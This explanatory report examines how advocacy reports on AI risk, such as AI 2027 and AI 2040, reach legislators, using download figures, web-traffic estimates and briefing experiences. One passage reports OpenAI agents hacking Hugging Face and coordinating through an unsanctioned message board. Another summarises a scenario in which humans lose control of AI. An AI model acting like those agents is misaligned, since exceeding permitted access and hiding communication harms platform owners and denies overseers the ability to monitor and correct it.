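# Advocacy reports on AI risk: who reads them, who believes them and whether they change policy

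## What these reports are and what they are meant to do

Advocacy reports on AI risk are published studies, scenarios and briefs whose authors want governments to act on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Those dangers range from AI-assisted bioterrorism to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Advocacy organisations issue these reports. The term here covers any group seeking a particular policy, or a change in how people see a problem, whether it calls itself a campaign, a think tank or a research institute. Their intended readers are decision makers, meaning the people who set, draft or enforce policy, including legislators, ministers, officials and their staff. Staff are included because ministers often read only an adviser's summary of a report.

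ControlAI, a campaign group that started in London, is among the most openly political organizations in the field. It wants binding limits on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and its staff brief members of parliament in person. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, does research and teaching, and publicly calls for international "red lines" on AI.

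GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is harder to classify. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director describes the mission as helping decision makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". GovAI spent $11.9 million on research, fellowships and policy work in 2025, almost double the 2024 figure. One of its studies that year found that the total cost of a data centre was similar in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Another traced the history of British AI policy and proposed a new regulator for advanced AI. Because GovAI publishes both kinds of study, readers cannot tell from the publisher alone whether a document is advocacy.

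The AI Futures Project is a forecasting nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own AI research and must then choose between racing a Chinese rival and slowing down. Humans lose control in the ending where the company races and keep it in the ending where it slows down. In July 2026 the group followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

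### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's announcement of its *AI 2040* scenario describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The introduction to the group's *AI 2027* scenario gives predictive accuracy as the goal and describes it as "not a recommendation or exhortation".

There is a fair case for taking Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors at their word about the aims of *AI 2027*, the earlier scenario. They wrote it forwards, asking at each stage what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing simulations of how events might unfold) and comments from more than 100 people. In a footnote, they deny mixing forecast with recommendation to make the forecast come true, writing that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog lists being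 correct as the group's first priority, reaching a wide audience as its second and reaching powerful groups as "maybe third".

Some people who lobby on AI policy read the document differently. They argue from its design that a disclaimer does little to reduce the appeal of the happy ending. The story has two endings, a red one that goes badly and a green one that goes well. In the green ending, the White House centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight. The scenario is detailed enough for an official to imagine carrying out those steps, and the technical research behind it is on separate pages for readers who want more.

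The authors' other statements partly support the lobbyists. The box that says the slowdown ending is not meant as a roadmap also says the authors think slowing down is better than racing. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo oversees "research and policy recommendations", and the co-author Thomas Larsen previously founded the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy organisation. Congressional staffers and journalists have taken part in the group's exercises.

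*AI 2027* is best classed as an advocacy report because its authors wanted to change how people see a problem. They hoped to "spark a broad conversation about where we're headed" and how to steer towards a better future. Calling it advocacy doesn't imply bad faith or settle whether the forecast is good, but it does mean that the report's effect should be judged separately from its accuracy. Even if every prediction came true, the report would have failed as advocacy if nobody with power had acted. It could also succeed by prompting action that makes its predictions wrong.

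People argue more about whom *AI 2040* is for than about what it is. Scott Alexander, who helped to write both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group moved its ideas on dividing up galaxies out of the main text because it feared they would put off Washington policymakers. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040* thread still suspected that much of it was "too 'out there'" to persuade politicians. Kokotajlo does not seem to expect quick success. In Axios' *First look* at the plan, he defended recommending the best course even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

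Alexander, speaking only for himself, suggests two other purposes for *AI 2040*. Voters can use it as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals, and governments can turn to it if a crisis makes them suddenly want a plan. Checking after six months whether any government had adopted the plan would show almost nothing about whether it could serve either purpose.

### From publication to action

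The most direct route from a report to a policy has five steps: an organisation publishes the report, and a decision maker comes across it, reads it, believes it and acts on it. Coming across it, or exposure, includes any contact with the report or its message, such as a download, a briefing or a news story. Scholars of research use have long described similar sequences. Landry's *Climbing the Ladder* divides the progress of social scientists' findings into six successive stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application.

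The losses at each stage multiply. The table illustrates this with 1,000 decision makers whom an organisation hopes to reach. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real report.

| Step | Share who continue from the step before (made up) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | – | 1,000 |
| Exposure | 50% | 500 |
| Reading | 40% | 200 |
| Belief | 50% | 100 |
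| Action | 20% | 20 |

An advocacy report may move few people to act even if no single step goes very badly. If half of the target audience hears of the report, 40 per cent of those people read it, half of the readers are convinced and 20 per cent of the convinced readers act, then only 2 per cent of the original audience acts (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02).

The shares multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. Perfect publicity would raise exposure from 50 to 100 per cent and the number who act from 20 to 40. Raising the share of convinced readers who act from 20 to 60 per cent, perhaps by giving them a specific amendment to support, would bring the number to 60 with no extra publicity, but an organisation that counts only downloads would miss this opportunity.

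Even the figure of 20 probably overstates the report's effect. People who already worry about AI are more likely to open a document about its dangers, and some of them would have acted anyway. The proper comparison is with what would have happened had nobody published the report. If 12 of the 20 would have taken the same step regardless, the report changed what 8 people did.

There is also an error in the other direction, because a report can convince people who haven't read it. Of the 500 people who came across the imaginary report, 300 never read it. Suppose 30 per cent of those 300 accept its main claim after hearing it from an adviser, a journalist or a campaigner, and 20 per cent of those convinced this way then act. That adds 18 people, nearly as many as the readers who acted.

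The AI Futures Project has used such routes. It has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, in four-hour sessions for eight to 14 people. A congressional staffer who spends an afternoon playing out an AI crisis may absorb more of *AI 2027* than someone who skims it. The group also gave *AI 2040* to Axios first. A minister could learn from the news story alone that *AI 2040* proposes a verified slowdown between the United States and China, and that it proposes AI companies be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

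The supporting argument tends to get lost on these routes. Alexander describes how much work the group put into an agreement that neither country could cheat on, with inspectors in each other's data centres and a hunt for every existing AI chip. A minister who has seen only the headline recommendation cannot judge whether such inspections would work. Belief then depends on source credibility, meaning how far people trust a claim because of who makes it, apart from the evidence for it. The minister may be trusting the adviser or the newspaper more than the researchers.

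### Three ways of using research

"Action" can mean several things. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a 1979 article by the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, describes seven models of research use, according to AcaWiki's summary. Later writers commonly use three broader categories: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

In instrumental use, the kind most authors hope for, a decision maker uses research to make a decision. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect this as a matter of course. Instrumental use requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and a question that information can help to settle. The findings must also be clear, arrive while those people are still deliberating, and not offend strong political interests. Weiss found that the decisions that studies did affect directly were usually narrow and low-level.

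The European Union's AI Act offers the right conditions for instrumental use. GovAI staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. If officials relied on one of those opinions to decide which systems the law covers, that was instrumental use. GovAI's Markus Anderljung also served as a vice-chair in drawing up the code of practice that details how companies can meet their obligations. A seat on a drafting panel makes such use more likely, but it doesn't prove that any particular paper shaped a clause.

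In conceptual use, research changes how people understand a problem without being tied to a particular decision. Weiss called this "enlightenment" and thought that most social research had its influence this way, as ideas spread slowly among informed publics. Conaway, whose career has bridged research and policy, also judges conceptual use far more common than instrumental use, in *Carrie Conaway recommends*, an appreciation of Weiss's earlier work. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise scholars' continued attention to a lone official who starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and decides.

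The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British civil servants a tool for conceptual use. Its publishers label it "not a statement of policy" and offer it as a planning aid. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), similarly offers five scenarios against which officials can test their policies. An official who tests a draft policy against a future of very rapid AI progress may drop an old assumption without having an immediate decision to make.

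Weiss thought enlightenment could do harm, because wrong generalisations spread along with sound ones and sensational findings can crowd out important work. This warning applies to dramatic scenarios, which spread more easily because they are vivid, whether or not they are accurate.

Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision already made. For example, a legislator who has already decided to vote for tighter controls on exporting AI chips to China might quote in a speech the episode of *AI 2027* in which Chinese spies steal an American company's model. The scenario did not cause that vote, but it may still help the cause, since Weiss observed that research is more likely to affect an outcome when there are already partisans ready to fight for it. Weiss also described a more cynical version, in which government agencies use research to deflect criticism.

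These differences distort the written record, because the legislator's speech leaves a quotation that looks like proof of influence, while the civil servant who quietly abandoned an assumption may leave no evidence.

### Read, believed, mattered

There are three separate questions to ask about a report: whether decision makers read it, whether they believed it and whether it made any difference. An answer to one is weak evidence about the others. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, but that does not show what he thought of it. A reader can also believe everything in a report and still do nothing, because the party leadership has other plans or because no relevant bill is expected.

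A report can also have influence without being believed, if a politician quotes it for advantage while privately thinking it far-fetched, or without being read, if an adviser turns two of its pages into a speech.

Even specialists have not always made these distinctions. The research review *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* included a definition of "use" that required only that someone mentally process the findings, even if this had no effect on anyone's decisions, actions or thinking. When an organisation says officials have "used" its report, it may mean only that someone took in the findings.

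## Counting readers

An organisation that wants to know whether anyone read its report usually starts with its website statistics. These are easy to collect and look exact, but nearly all of them measure exposure rather than reading. A web server records that it sent a file without recording whether the recipient opened it, or whether they were a minister's adviser or a student.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
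|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Each time someone fetches the file from one website | Copies on other sites, in emails or on paper; whether anyone opened the file |
| Page visits | Each arrival at the site | Whether the visitor read anything or had been there before |
| Unique visitors | Separate browsers or devices | The number of people, since one person with a phone and a laptop counts twice |
| Time on page | How long the page seemed to be in use | Reading on paper; whether the visitor had left the room |
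| Video watch time | Minutes played | Whether anyone was paying attention |
| Subscribers | People who asked for more | Whether they open what arrives |
| Press mentions | Stories or documents that name the report | How many people saw them; whether the writer got past the summary |

Download counts can understate or overstate the number of readers. An adviser who downloads a report once and leaves printed copies on ten desks is counted once, while a student who downloads it on three devices and gives up after a paragraph each time is counted three times.

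### Reports at the World Bank and the United Nations

Two international institutions have each counted downloads for more than a thousand of their reports. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) covers 1,611 policy reports from 2008 to 2012, mostly on a single country or sector, and counts how often people downloaded each PDF from the Bank's public website. Nobody downloaded 517 of them, almost a third. Nearly 40 per cent had between one and 100 downloads, about 13 per cent had at least 250, and only 25 reports had more than 1,000. The most downloaded, a 2009 study of Vietnam, had 2,955, a third of them for the Vietnamese edition.

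The reports averaged 110 downloads each, or 87 without the 25 most popular. Those 25 made up under 2 per cent of the reports but accounted for more than a fifth of all downloads. The median report had no more than 100 downloads.

Download counts also depend on when they are taken. Reports from 2008 averaged 159 downloads and those from 2012 averaged 46, largely because the older ones had been online longer. Downloads are also spread unevenly over time. One report had 544 in its third year, more than in its first two years combined, while another had 212 on a single day. A count taken a month after publication could make the second report look far more successful than the first.

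Doemeland and Trevino also looked for citations in Google Scholar, a search engine that covers government and think tank documents as well as academic journals. They found none for almost 87 per cent of the reports. Citation counts can miss some of a report's use, since officials can use it without writing a paper that cites it. The count also depends on the title. One report had two citations under its original title and more than 50 after its authors reissued it as a working paper under a new one.

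Press coverage was much more common. Doemeland and Trevino cite an earlier count by Reeves, in which 1,442 of 2,085 Bank titles (69 per cent) received some media coverage within three years of publication. The two studies covered different sets of documents. A single story was enough to count a title as covered, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people heard of any one report.

Press attention doesn't reliably bring readers either. The Bank gave journalists early access to 17 of the reports in the study through an online briefing centre. Those reports averaged 208 downloads, against 109 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for production costs, because expensive reports tended to get more downloads anyway. The 17 reports still had a clear lead in citations, averaging seven each against 0.9 for the rest. However, one report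 had 51 citations, more than two-fifths of the group's total, and its author had written a *New York Times* opinion piece that may have helped.

The study attracted a burst of news stories, some of which implied that hardly anyone used the World Bank's work. *Of report downloads and impact*, the Bank's reply, pointed out that the Bank had written many of the reports for one client government and delivered them directly, by email or on paper. Others dealt with narrow technical questions or guided the Bank's own lending, and were on the public website only because of a transparency policy. The Bank counted more than 3.4 million downloads across all its publications and data in two years.

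The reply gives a convincing reason to think that a report with a count of zero may still have been read. If an education ministry commissions a study of why girls leave school and receives it by email, nobody in the ministry needs to visit the website. The evidence that clients then acted on the reports is weaker. In a survey of government counterparts, 77 per cent of those who answered the question said that the Bank's work had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions. But the Bank had answers for only 113 of the 210 projects, and the head of each project could choose who received the survey. If none of the other projects changed anything, the share falls to about 41 per cent, and it could be lower still if project heads chose friendly respondents.

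The reply also fits some reports better than others. Almost half of the 1,611 reports had a stated aim of informing public debate, and for those a tiny audience is a failing. They were downloaded more than the rest, and their project leaders judged that 46 per cent of them had fully met the aim, but the download counts suggest much less success. In AI policy, an expert opinion of the kind GovAI's staff gave the European Commission could achieve its purpose with a dozen readers, but *AI 2027*, which was written in the hope of starting a broad conversation, needed many more.

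The UN's download figures are higher but similarly lopsided. Its Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, nearly 20 per cent more than in 1990, according to the UN's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). Nearly 65 per cent had fewer than 2,000 downloads, while the top 5 per cent had at least 5,500. Secretary-General António Guterres told member states that one in five reports had fewer than 1,000 downloads and that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading", the Cyprus Mail reported. The one-in-five figure is less certain than the others, because what looks like a stray drafting note in an unedited version of the review puts it at 10 per cent.

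A thousand downloads would therefore put a report in the top 2 per cent at the World Bank and near the bottom fifth at the UN. No single download count is good for every report, partly because the intended audiences differ so much in size. The UN has 193 member states. If a report was meant for their governments, and five people in each delegation downloaded it and nobody else did, it would have reached every government with 965 downloads, a low total by UN standards.

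### Audiences for work on AI risk

*AI 2027* had a much larger audience. The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and that 166,000 watched its authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a funding appeal on the donation site Manifund, the AI Futures Project (2025) again reported about one million unique visitors, along with 5,000 blog subscribers, or one for every 200 visitors. Subscribing takes more interest than following a link, so the subscriber count is probably a better guide to how many people wanted to keep up with the group's arguments.

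Far more people came across the scenario on YouTube. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, made a film about it in 2025 and expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December the film had 8.9 million. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29 per cent of the film, and the total watch time was 1.4 million hours.

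The film also brought the channel about 197,000 new subscribers, roughly one for every 45 views. Even if every one of them watched the channel's second long film once, they would account for only 7 per cent of its 2.7 million views. Most of the audience must have come from somewhere else, such as YouTube's recommendations or links from friends. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who is watching or whether the films change what anyone does.

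Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported 987,000 active users of its website in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024. It also counted 10,300 newsletter subscribers, 6,700 other websites that linked to it and 107 "notable mentions" in the media and in reports. The AI Futures Project's figure for *AI 2027* is close to Epoch's user total, but it covers a single scenario over a few weeks rather than a whole website over a year.

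Epoch AI's traffic is also a poor guide to how many people read its reports. It published 14 reports and papers in 2025, but its most visited page was the front page of a hub that compares AI models' test scores. Someone who checks scores there every week may never have opened a report. The count of mentions also combines different audiences. The examples Epoch AI singles out include a Federal Reserve note, a *Financial Times* article, an International Energy Agency report and a supplement to *AI 2027* itself. Each counts as one mention, although one from a central bank and one from another AI forecasting group suggest very different readers.

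All these audience figures come from the organisations themselves, and two of the three had a reason to make them sound impressive. The AI Futures Project repeated its visitor count in a fundraising appeal, and Epoch AI published its figures while trying to raise $3 million. The figures may be accurate, but they need an outside check.

Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates website traffic, provides a partial check. It gives no visitor total for *AI 2027*, but it ranked the site 65,045th in the world in October 2025, between the 80,000 Hours site, with an estimated 988,000 visits that month, and Epoch AI's, with 410,000. For the other sites on the list, a better rank always goes with more visits. If that holds for *AI 2027*, the site still drew several hundred thousand visits that month, half a year after publication, which makes a million visitors at launch easy to believe.

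### From visits to reading

Similarweb also estimated that the average visit to the *AI 2027* site that month lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds. Multiplying this time by a reading speed gives the number of words a visitor could read. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants and estimated the average silent reading speed in English at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction.

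In an average visit, someone reading without pause at the non-fiction rate gets through about 655 words (2.75 minutes × 238 words per minute). The AI Futures Project's scenario runs to roughly 15,000 words before it splits into two endings, so an average visit covers about 4 per cent of that, little more than the introduction. At the fiction rate, it covers just under 5 per cent. Reaching the split would take 63 minutes at the non-fiction rate, and the print edition, with its notes and appendices, may be more than twice as long.

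The same calculation helps to explain the UN's problem. Reports to its main bodies average about 11,300 words, or 47 minutes of reading. Reading 1,100 reports of that length would take a diplomat about 870 hours, or nearly 22 working weeks.

Similarweb's estimates for other websites about AI help show whether 655 words is unusually low. LessWrong is a discussion forum, METR tests what AI models can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

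| Website, October 2025 | Average visit | Words at 238 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 4 min 30 s | 1,071 |
| *AI 2027* | 2 min 45 s | 655 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2 min 37 s | 623 |
| Epoch AI | 1 min 18 s | 309 |
| METR | 1 min 18 s | 309 |
| AI Futures Project (its main site) | 50 s | 198 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 39 s | 155 |

Visitors stayed on *AI 2027* longer than on most other sites, but a short visit can still give people what they came for. Someone looking for a single test score on Epoch AI can find it in 78 seconds, which is barely enough time to learn what *AI 2027* is.

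Averages also hide differences between readers. Suppose that in 28 of 1,000 visits to the scenario, the visitor reads everything up to the two endings, which takes 63 minutes, and in the other 972 the visitor leaves after one minute. The average visit lasts about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The average would be the same if all 1,000 visitors read 655 words and stopped, but then nobody would reach the main argument. For a report meant to persuade, the 28 long visits probably matter more than the other 972 combined, and the average alone can't show whether there were any long visits.

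The average visit length limits how many visits can have been complete readings. At 2 minutes 45 seconds per visit, at most 44 visitors in 1,000 could have read the whole text at normal speed in one sitting, even if everyone else left at once. Similarly, the average view of the 80,000 Hours film lasted 29 per cent of its length, so at most 29 per cent of views can have been complete. The true share must be lower because many people who gave up had watched part of the film.

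These sums depend on how visits are timed, and Similarweb labels its figures as estimates. Many analytics tools time a visit from the first recorded action to the last, so someone who reads one long page for an hour and then closes it may be recorded as staying for a few seconds. That visit may also count towards the "bounce rate", the share of visits that end on the page where they began, which Similarweb put at 49 per cent for *AI 2027*. People who read the scenario over several evenings produce several short visits, and those who print it are recorded for only a minute. A forgotten browser tab, by contrast, can be recorded as a long visit. Visitors in October may also have been less committed than those who came in April, when the scenario was new.

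The rough numbers are still useful. If the first million visitors each visited once and behaved like those in the imaginary example, about 28,000 people read the scenario as far as the two endings. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, 2,800 readers would nearly match the total downloads of the World Bank's most popular report, and presumably some people who downloaded that report never read it.

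It is harder to say whether the film or the text had more effect. A million visits to the text, at 2 minutes 45 seconds each, add up to about 46,000 hours, while people watched the film for 1.4 million hours, about 30 times as long. But 80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of watching is worth only between a third and a 300th of an hour spent reading its own website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it most wants to reach, and they may be only half attending, although fewer of them would have come across the organisation otherwise. On those estimates, the film was worth somewhere between ten times and a tenth as much as all those visits to the text. Better traffic data wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about how watching affects people.

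### Judging an ordinary report

The audience of *AI 2027* is a bad yardstick for other reports. A policy brief with 300 downloads would look unsuccessful beside it, but the same number would have put the brief in the top 13 per cent at the World Bank. It is fairer to compare a report's audience with the median for similar reports from the same organisation after the same length of time online. The median is more suitable than the average because one very popular report can raise the average far above what most reports achieve.

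The World Bank and the UN also supplied their own figures, but theirs are more useful here because they cover whole collections of reports, including the failures, and embarrassed the institutions that released them. AI organisations mostly publish numbers for their successes or for their websites as a whole. A group whose last three briefs had 80 readers each has little reason to announce it, so anyone who relies on the published figures will overestimate how many people read a typical report on AI risk.

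Some of the success of *AI 2027* also comes from its subject and form, which other reports can't easily copy. 80,000 Hours observed that the scenario "seems to do well by default". A BBC World Service video about it drew an unusually large audience for the broadcaster, and one YouTuber's video on it drew 8.1 times her usual audience. A well-made video would probably not do as much for a technical paper on chip inspections.

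Hits are hard to predict, even for the people who make them. The film's audience was at least 178 times what 80,000 Hours had expected. An organisation that issues ten reports may get most of its readers from one of them without knowing which it will be. A year with few readers is therefore weak evidence that its work has got worse, and the fame of one report gives little evidence that anybody read the rest.

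## Finding out whether decision makers see the research

An organisation that hopes to influence policy needs to know whether its work reached particular decision makers, and website statistics can't show this. Decision makers seldom look for a report on AI risk themselves. It usually reaches them through an aide, a visiting researcher, a journalist, a colleague or someone else.

### How reports reach an office

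In the US Congress, the first person to see a report is often an aide who also covers several other subjects. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) describes working as Senator Mark Kelly's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024. Wagstaff analysed AI bills, trained colleagues to use AI, met companies, constituents and federal agencies, and also covered space and aviation. Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for new AI laws, and Kelly chose among them. One became a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers about AI, which Kelly and a Republican senator introduced 11 months after Wagstaff arrived in Washington. An organisation with its own proposal would have done best to contact Wagstaff early in the drafting of that list.

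Such specialists are scarce. A scheme that places scientists in Congress had 36 fellows for about 90 openings, by Wagstaff's count. Wagstaff belonged to a special AI group of six, one of whom came from GovAI. That person may have brought research into an office as a new member of staff, and download counts would not record it.

Lawmakers also learn from each other. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study staff briefings, group discussion and "cue-taking", in which a lawmaker follows a colleague's lead. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer recalls briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills. Each heard about four bills, which Zelizer picked at random from 16. Where cue-taking is common, one committee member who understands a report may sway others who have never seen it.

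A team from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative spent months preparing a briefing of under five minutes for Evidence Week 2026, an event in the British Parliament. The briefing explained how Britain could secure access to the most advanced AI. Wymes (2026), in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, recalls that few conversations followed the script. Many ended with an exchange of contact details, which Wymes thinks may have been worth more than any single briefing.

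ControlAI asks lawmakers for 45 minutes of their time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its adviser García Martínez recommends emailing them without an introduction and following up repeatedly, because a reply often depends on the email being at the top of a crowded inbox at the right moment. García Martínez usually brings recent newspaper articles, and more often than not the parliamentarian asks to keep them.

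Research can also reach decision makers through newspapers, without any contact with the researchers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI about OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described the incident as "widely reported" and mentioned that the agents had communicated through "an unsanctioned message board". METR had investigated the incident and published findings about that message board in August. If Onwurah learned this detail from the press, METR's research contributed to a question put to a minister, but a search for METR's name would miss this because the letter doesn't mention METR.

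At hearings, several lawmakers can listen to a few experts at once. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell have both warned that people could lose control of AI, and senators could hear that warning from them without reading a report.

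Anyone can respond to a public consultation, so each response may compete with thousands of others for officials' attention. Wagstaff counts more than 10,000 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. At five minutes each, one official would need about 830 hours to read them, or nearly five months of full-time work. The White House's plan for AI research and development drew only 350. In Australia, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), the government received 510 submissions on AI policy and its three ministerial roundtables had 64 participants, so most people who wrote in can't have put their case to a minister in person.

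The subject of a submission affects how much it stands out. The head of CeSIA makes this point in a 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, after searching 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then used an AI model to check every submission by meaning, and it found 108 that raised the loss of human control or something similar. The head of CeSIA accepted that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1 per cent of submissions discussed human extinction or anything comparable.

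### Little time and uneven knowledge

Few of these routes give anyone much time to read a long document. García Martínez reports that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Most of the staff who spoke to ControlAI wanted to know more about AI, but often said they didn't have time.

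García Martínez also estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer considered ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" ControlAI has since given more than 140 briefings and still describes small teams with no time to find and interpret technical papers.

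These are one campaign's impressions, and nobody tested the lawmakers' knowledge. Just over a third of the first 70 or so lawmakers were MPs, about 25 people or 4 per cent of the House of Commons. All of the lawmakers had agreed to meet a group that warns of human extinction. They may have been more curious about AI than their colleagues, or those who already understood it may have declined the invitation. ControlAI also has an interest in concluding that lawmakers know little about AI, because that supports the case for its briefings.

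The head of CeSIA gives a bleaker estimate, saying that at least a third of the policymakers they had met at international forums did not know that serious people think AI poses a big problem. CeSIA does this kind of outreach, and its head tells readers to "discount accordingly". Wymes met a wider range of people in Parliament, including visitors who already knew a lot about AI infrastructure, although people who stop at a stand about AI are hardly typical either.

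The evidence about time is more consistent. Wagstaff advises scientists to write a one-page brief and, ideally, to deliver it in person. In the introduction to *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, which reports a trial with state legislators, Scott, Collier and colleagues note that policymakers are most likely to use research that is timely, relevant and brief, and that gives them a chance to interact with researchers. A 500-word page takes about two minutes to read, whereas the main text of *AI 2027* takes an hour, which is a lot to ask of an aide who also handles constituents' complaints.

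Long reports can still be useful. An adviser who has two minutes for the summary may later need the other 60 pages to answer a sceptical minister. But an organisation that publishes only the long version is relying on someone else to write a summary.

### Papers behind paywalls

Some officials who want to read research can't access it. People who work with governments say some staff in several British and American departments, the European Union and the United Nations lack subscriptions to the academic journals they need. In one story, a chief scientific adviser relied on Sci-Hub, a website that distributes papers without the publishers' permission. In another, a minister's office took on interns partly for their university logins. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials reportedly had to ask academics on secondment to fetch articles for them.

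These stories are second-hand, and they don't show how common the problem is. It is probably smaller for technical work on AI, because researchers post much of it online for free. Specialist newsletters can be harder to get than papers. An American official may have to pay for a subscription personally, and federal ethics rules generally forbid accepting one as a gift if it is worth more than $20.

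Advocacy reports are nearly always free, but the studies they rely on may not be. An official who can't read those studies can't check the report's claims and has to trust the organisation that made them. An author can reduce this problem with little effort by citing free versions where they exist and describing the key evidence in enough detail for a reader to judge it without the original.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

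Emailing every office costs little. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) measured how legislators respond to emails about AI. They worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invite them to a webinar that December. They registered the study's design in advance, which made it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

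Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two were controls, with basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Two offered expert information, with neutral facts about AI and a link to a fact sheet. The other two told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and technological competition and the other ethics and social effects.

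An office counted as engaged if someone clicked through to the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two results as equal. They had expected technical expertise to matter more in such a complicated field, and were also surprised that the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones.

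In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff add that legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more overall. This is a problem for campaigners, because the offices with the fewest other sources of information were the hardest to reach. Offices were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed laws on AI.

The 28 and 34 per cent are increases over the engagement rate for the control emails, which neither the study's abstract nor the article gives. The number of offices that engaged depends heavily on that rate. If the researchers divided the emails evenly, about 2,430 offices received each kind of content. The table shows how many of them would have engaged at three hypothetical starting rates.

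| Control offices that engage (made up) | Control | Expert information | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 31 | 33 |
| 2% | 49 | 62 | 65 |
| 10% | 243 | 311 | 326 |

At a starting rate of 2 per cent, using stories would gain the think tank 16 more offices, or about one for every 150 emails, and more than 97 per cent of offices would still ignore it. The difference between stories and expert information would be only three offices. An organisation could truthfully advertise a "34 per cent increase in engagement", but its audience would still be very small. At a starting rate of 10 per cent, the same increase would add 83 offices, which might justify a good deal of work on the wording.

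A click is weak evidence of a decision maker's interest, because it takes only a second and can come from an intern. Attending the webinar is better evidence, but the headline figures combine attendance with clicks. The control emails linked to an organisation's website, which is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest, so some of the increase may reflect a more tempting link. Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", but they measured interest and did not test whether anyone's opinion changed.

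The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people were writing to legislators about AI. Response rates could have risen since then as interest in AI grew, or fallen as legislators received more email about it. An organisation can test its own emails by sending two versions to random halves of its mailing list, provided it reports the number of offices that responded as well as the percentage difference.

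### Competing for meetings

Companies also compete for decision makers' attention, and they get more of it than advocacy groups do. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society had 12, and academics and research institutes had one. Google alone had ten. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it published the count in November, so the figures don't cover the full year.

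Every charity and campaign group with a view on AI, whether it was concerned about copyright, policing or extinction, had to share those 12 meetings. An organisation that got two of them would have had a sixth of civil society's total.

Members of the European Parliament were somewhat more accessible. Corporate Europe Observatory searched the titles of the meetings that members publicly declared for 2023, using "artificial intelligence" and similar phrases in several languages, and found 277 on AI. Two-thirds of these were with industry, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022. The busiest month was March, when members proposed obligations for general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

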